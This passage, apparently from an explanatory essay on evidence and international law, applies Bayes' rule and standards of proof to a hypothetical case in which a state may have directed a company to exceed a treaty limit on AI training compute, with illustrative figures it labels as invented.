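new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The odds compare the probability that the state directed the run with the probability that it did not. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the state directed the run, divided by the chance of seeing it if the state did not. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

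Suppose the inspectors start with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that the state directed the breach, perhaps because they think a government is behind about one in five breaches of this kind. This figure and all the percentages in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the state directed the run | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of state direction |
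|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| State shareholding | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| Priority electricity | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Intelligence report | 45% | 15% | 3 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Refused inspection | 80% | 20% | 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The inspectors turn odds into a probability by dividing the odds by the odds plus one, so 9 to 1 becomes 9/10. This works only if the two hypotheses cover every possibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains. "The state did not direct the run" therefore has to include the cases where the company acted alone, where it guessed what ministers wanted, and where the government knew and did nothing.

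Taken alone, the refusal would raise the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. An innocent government would refuse only 20% of the time, but that does not make a government that refuses 80% likely to be guilty, because the probability of guilt also depends on the starting odds.

The inspectors can multiply all four ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that whether they assume the state directed the run or assume it did not, learning about one piece doesn't change how likely they are to see another. Suppose the neutral expert finds that the analysts wrote their report in June, after the refusal, and that the refusal was their main reason for believing a doubtful source. The report then adds almost nothing to the refusal, and the two together might count for 4 instead of 12. The four items would then multiply the starting odds by 12 (1.5 × 2 × 4) instead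 of 36, giving final odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

Wrongly assuming that events are independent has contributed to at least one miscarriage of justice. Sally Clark lost two baby sons in Britain, and an expert told her trial that the chance of a sudden unexplained death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two deaths. But the brothers might have shared a genetic or environmental risk, which would make a second death much more likely after the first. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

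The shareholding and the electricity may also overlap. If the energy ministry gives priority to every company the state owns, the electricity is partly a consequence of the shareholding. If these two together count for 2, and the report and the refusal together count for 4, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

The likelihood ratio for the refusal is particularly uncertain, because a government that merely tolerated the run also has something to hide. Suppose such a government would refuse 80% of the time, the same as one that had ordered the run, while a government that knew nothing would refuse 10% of the time. If half of the governments that gave no order had tolerated the run, 45% of all those that gave no order would refuse. The likelihood ratio would be less than 2. Even with four independent items, the final probability would be 80% instead of 90%.

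The starting odds matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sensitivity analysis, in which investigators repeat the calculation with a range of plausible starting points. If the inspectors started at odds of 1 to 19, they would reach 65% if the evidence were independent and 39% if the report depended on the refusal. If they started at even odds, they would reach 97% and 92% respectively. A government defending itself would argue for the lower starting point, and the inspectors would have little hard data to refute it.

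### Comparing the results with the standards of proof

| Standard of proof | Illustrative threshold | Independent evidence (90%) | Report depends on refusal (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | 40% | Met | Met |
| Balance of probabilities | More than 50% | Met | Met |
| Fully conclusive evidence | 95% | Not met | Not met |

No court has set such numbers for these international standards, and judges would probably disagree about them. With these thresholds, the dependence between the report and the refusal does not change any result. It would matter under the "clear and convincing" standard that the legal scholar James Green recommended for the International Court of Justice. If that standard meant 80%, the claimant would succeed with 90% and fail with 75%.

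A decision-maker can choose a threshold by comparing the harm of blaming an innocent government with the harm of clearing a guilty one. They should find against the state only if the odds that the state directed the developer are greater than the first harm divided by the second. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is a probability of 50%. If blaming an innocent government is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%, and if it is nineteen times as harmful, 95%.

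This helps explain why the same file might justify extra inspections but not the kind of compensation that the IIMM says the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to pay.

### Should judges use probability?

This calculation is an example of legal probabilism, the use of probability theory to analyse evidence and trial decisions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minority view among legal scholars. Its supporters point out that judges have to weigh uncertain evidence whether or not they use numbers, and that a calculation can expose mistakes they might otherwise miss. In Halvik's case, the calculation shows that the inspectors need to know when the analysts wrote their report.

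Critics object that the numbers are often arbitrary. In 1964 a mathematician told a California jury that there was a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would match a description of two robbers. The jury convicted a couple who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because features such as a beard and a moustache often go together and partly because no reliable method had produced the individual probabilities. The inspectors' figure of 45% for the intelligence report has the same weakness, since nobody has a large collection of similar cases to count.

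Another objection is that even a high probability may not be enough. In a well-known thought experiment, a bus injures a colour-blind woman in a town where one company, Blue Bus, owns 80% of the buses. There is an 80% chance that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her, yet most people feel that she should not win a lawsuit on that figure alone. Ross (2024) focuses on this "proof paradox" in a book about whether legal proof is simply a matter of probability.

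The same problem could arise under the treaty. If governments had directed 96 of the last 100 breaches, the inspectors might start with a 96% probability that Halvik's government was responsible, which is above the 95% threshold before they have looked at any evidence about Halvik. A finding on that basis would be unfair, because nothing the government did could have prevented it.

To deal with this, some scholars would also require the evidence to be reasonably complete. That requirement is sensible when the claimant has failed to look for obvious evidence. Applied to Halvik, however, it could reward the government for its refusal, since the most important missing documents are in the ministry's files. A panel should therefore ask who caused the gap before holding it against the claimant.

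Probabilities can also fall quickly when a claim has several parts. The claimant may need to prove both that an official gave Halvik an instruction and that the instruction covered exceeding the limit. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. A panel that considered each part separately could find direction on the balance of probabilities even though direction was less likely than not.

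The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen propose instead that the version of events that best explains the evidence should win. This is closer to how judges write their decisions, and it need not conflict with Bayes' rule, because a likelihood ratio also measures how well two explanations fit the same evidence. For Halvik, the best approach is probably to use the calculation to find weak assumptions and decide what to investigate next, and then explain the finding in words. A panel that announced a probability of 90% would claim more precision than its evidence could support.

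### Three decision-makers, one file

Suppose the other members take the file to the International Court of Justice, and the judges require fully conclusive evidence because the government is accused of secretly ordering a breach. If the judges tested each alternative explanation as Klamberg recommends for genocidal intent, Halvik's wish for a better product would not help the government, because the company could have wanted a better product and also been following orders.

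The government has a stronger alternative explanation. In September, Halvik was competing for a large contract with the industry ministry, and its chief executive may have decided that a bigger model would win it. That would rule out state direction, and it is consistent with the shareholding, the electricity and even the refusal, because the ministry might want to keep the contract secret. Only the intelligence report contradicts this explanation, and the judges can't test the report's source.

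The claim of direction would therefore probably fail, whether the estimate was 75% or 90%. Marko Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, sees a more flexible approach to evidence in the Myanmar judgment, which might help the claimant. But the judges in that case did not have to connect a private company's decision to a minister.

A treaty body that required only "reasonable grounds to believe" would probably find against the government. The four items together make direction a reasonable conclusion, and the body would not have to rule out the chief executive's interest in the contract as an alternative explanation. It should still word its finding carefully, because if it made the same finding in 100 cases, each with an accurately estimated 75% probability of direction, about 25 of the governments would be innocent. The government should therefore be able to reopen the case by producing the letters.

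Under a treaty with a duty to prevent, the claimant could argue about what officials should have known, without proving that they gave an order. The electricity then becomes the most important evidence. Suppose Halvik told the energy ministry in its application that it needed the 150 megawatts to train one model. With the chip power and speed assumed earlier for a 100-megawatt site, that would allow about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 120 days. An official could have calculated that the run might far exceed the limit, and the government could easily have used the fund's majority to demand an explanation.

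The government would probably lose this claim even if the panel ignored both the intelligence report and the refusal. Its best defence would be that Halvik had lied, for example by saying that it needed the power to answer customers' questions. The panel would then have to decide whether a competent regulator would have checked. If the treaty required an inspection of every data centre above 100 megawatts and nobody had visited Halvik's, this defence would not help the government much.

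### One written order

In July, a former assistant to Halvik's chief executive gives the inspectors a letter dated 6 October. In it, a deputy minister of industry instructs the company to train its next model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Experts confirm the digital signature and find the same letter in a backup of Halvik's email. The company revised its plans two days after receiving it.

Suppose such a letter would come to light in 20% of cases in which a state had directed a run, and a forged letter would appear and survive all these checks in only 0.1% of cases without direction. The likelihood ratio is then 200. On its own, the letter would raise the odds of direction from 1:4 to 50:1, or a probability of 98%. Added to the weaker version of the file, it would raise them from 3:1 to 600:1, or more than 99.8%.

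These results depend on how reliable the authentication is. If a hostile intelligence service could have planted the email and stolen the signing key, a false letter might pass the checks 5% of the time, and the ratio would be only 4. The letter alone would leave the probability at 50%. Adding the weaker file would raise it to 92%, still below the illustrative threshold for fully conclusive evidence. The inspectors should therefore spend much more effort testing the letter than refining their estimates for the shareholding or the electricity.

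| Decision-maker | Finding on the original file | Finding with the authenticated order |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Direction not proved | Direction probably proved |
| Treaty body using reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds to believe that the state directed the run | The same finding, with evidence that a court could also use |
| Treaty with a duty to prevent | The state failed to prevent the run | The state directed the run, and any heavier penalties apply |

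The letter makes the most difference at the International Court of Justice, because it removes the government's best alternative explanation. Halvik may still have hoped to win the contract, but it also had an instruction that covered the exact size of the run. The government could reply that the deputy minister acted without permission, but that would probably not help if the deputy minister was acting in an official capacity. A better answer would be a second letter, sent before 1 November, in which the minister withdrew the instruction and told Halvik to stay within the limit.
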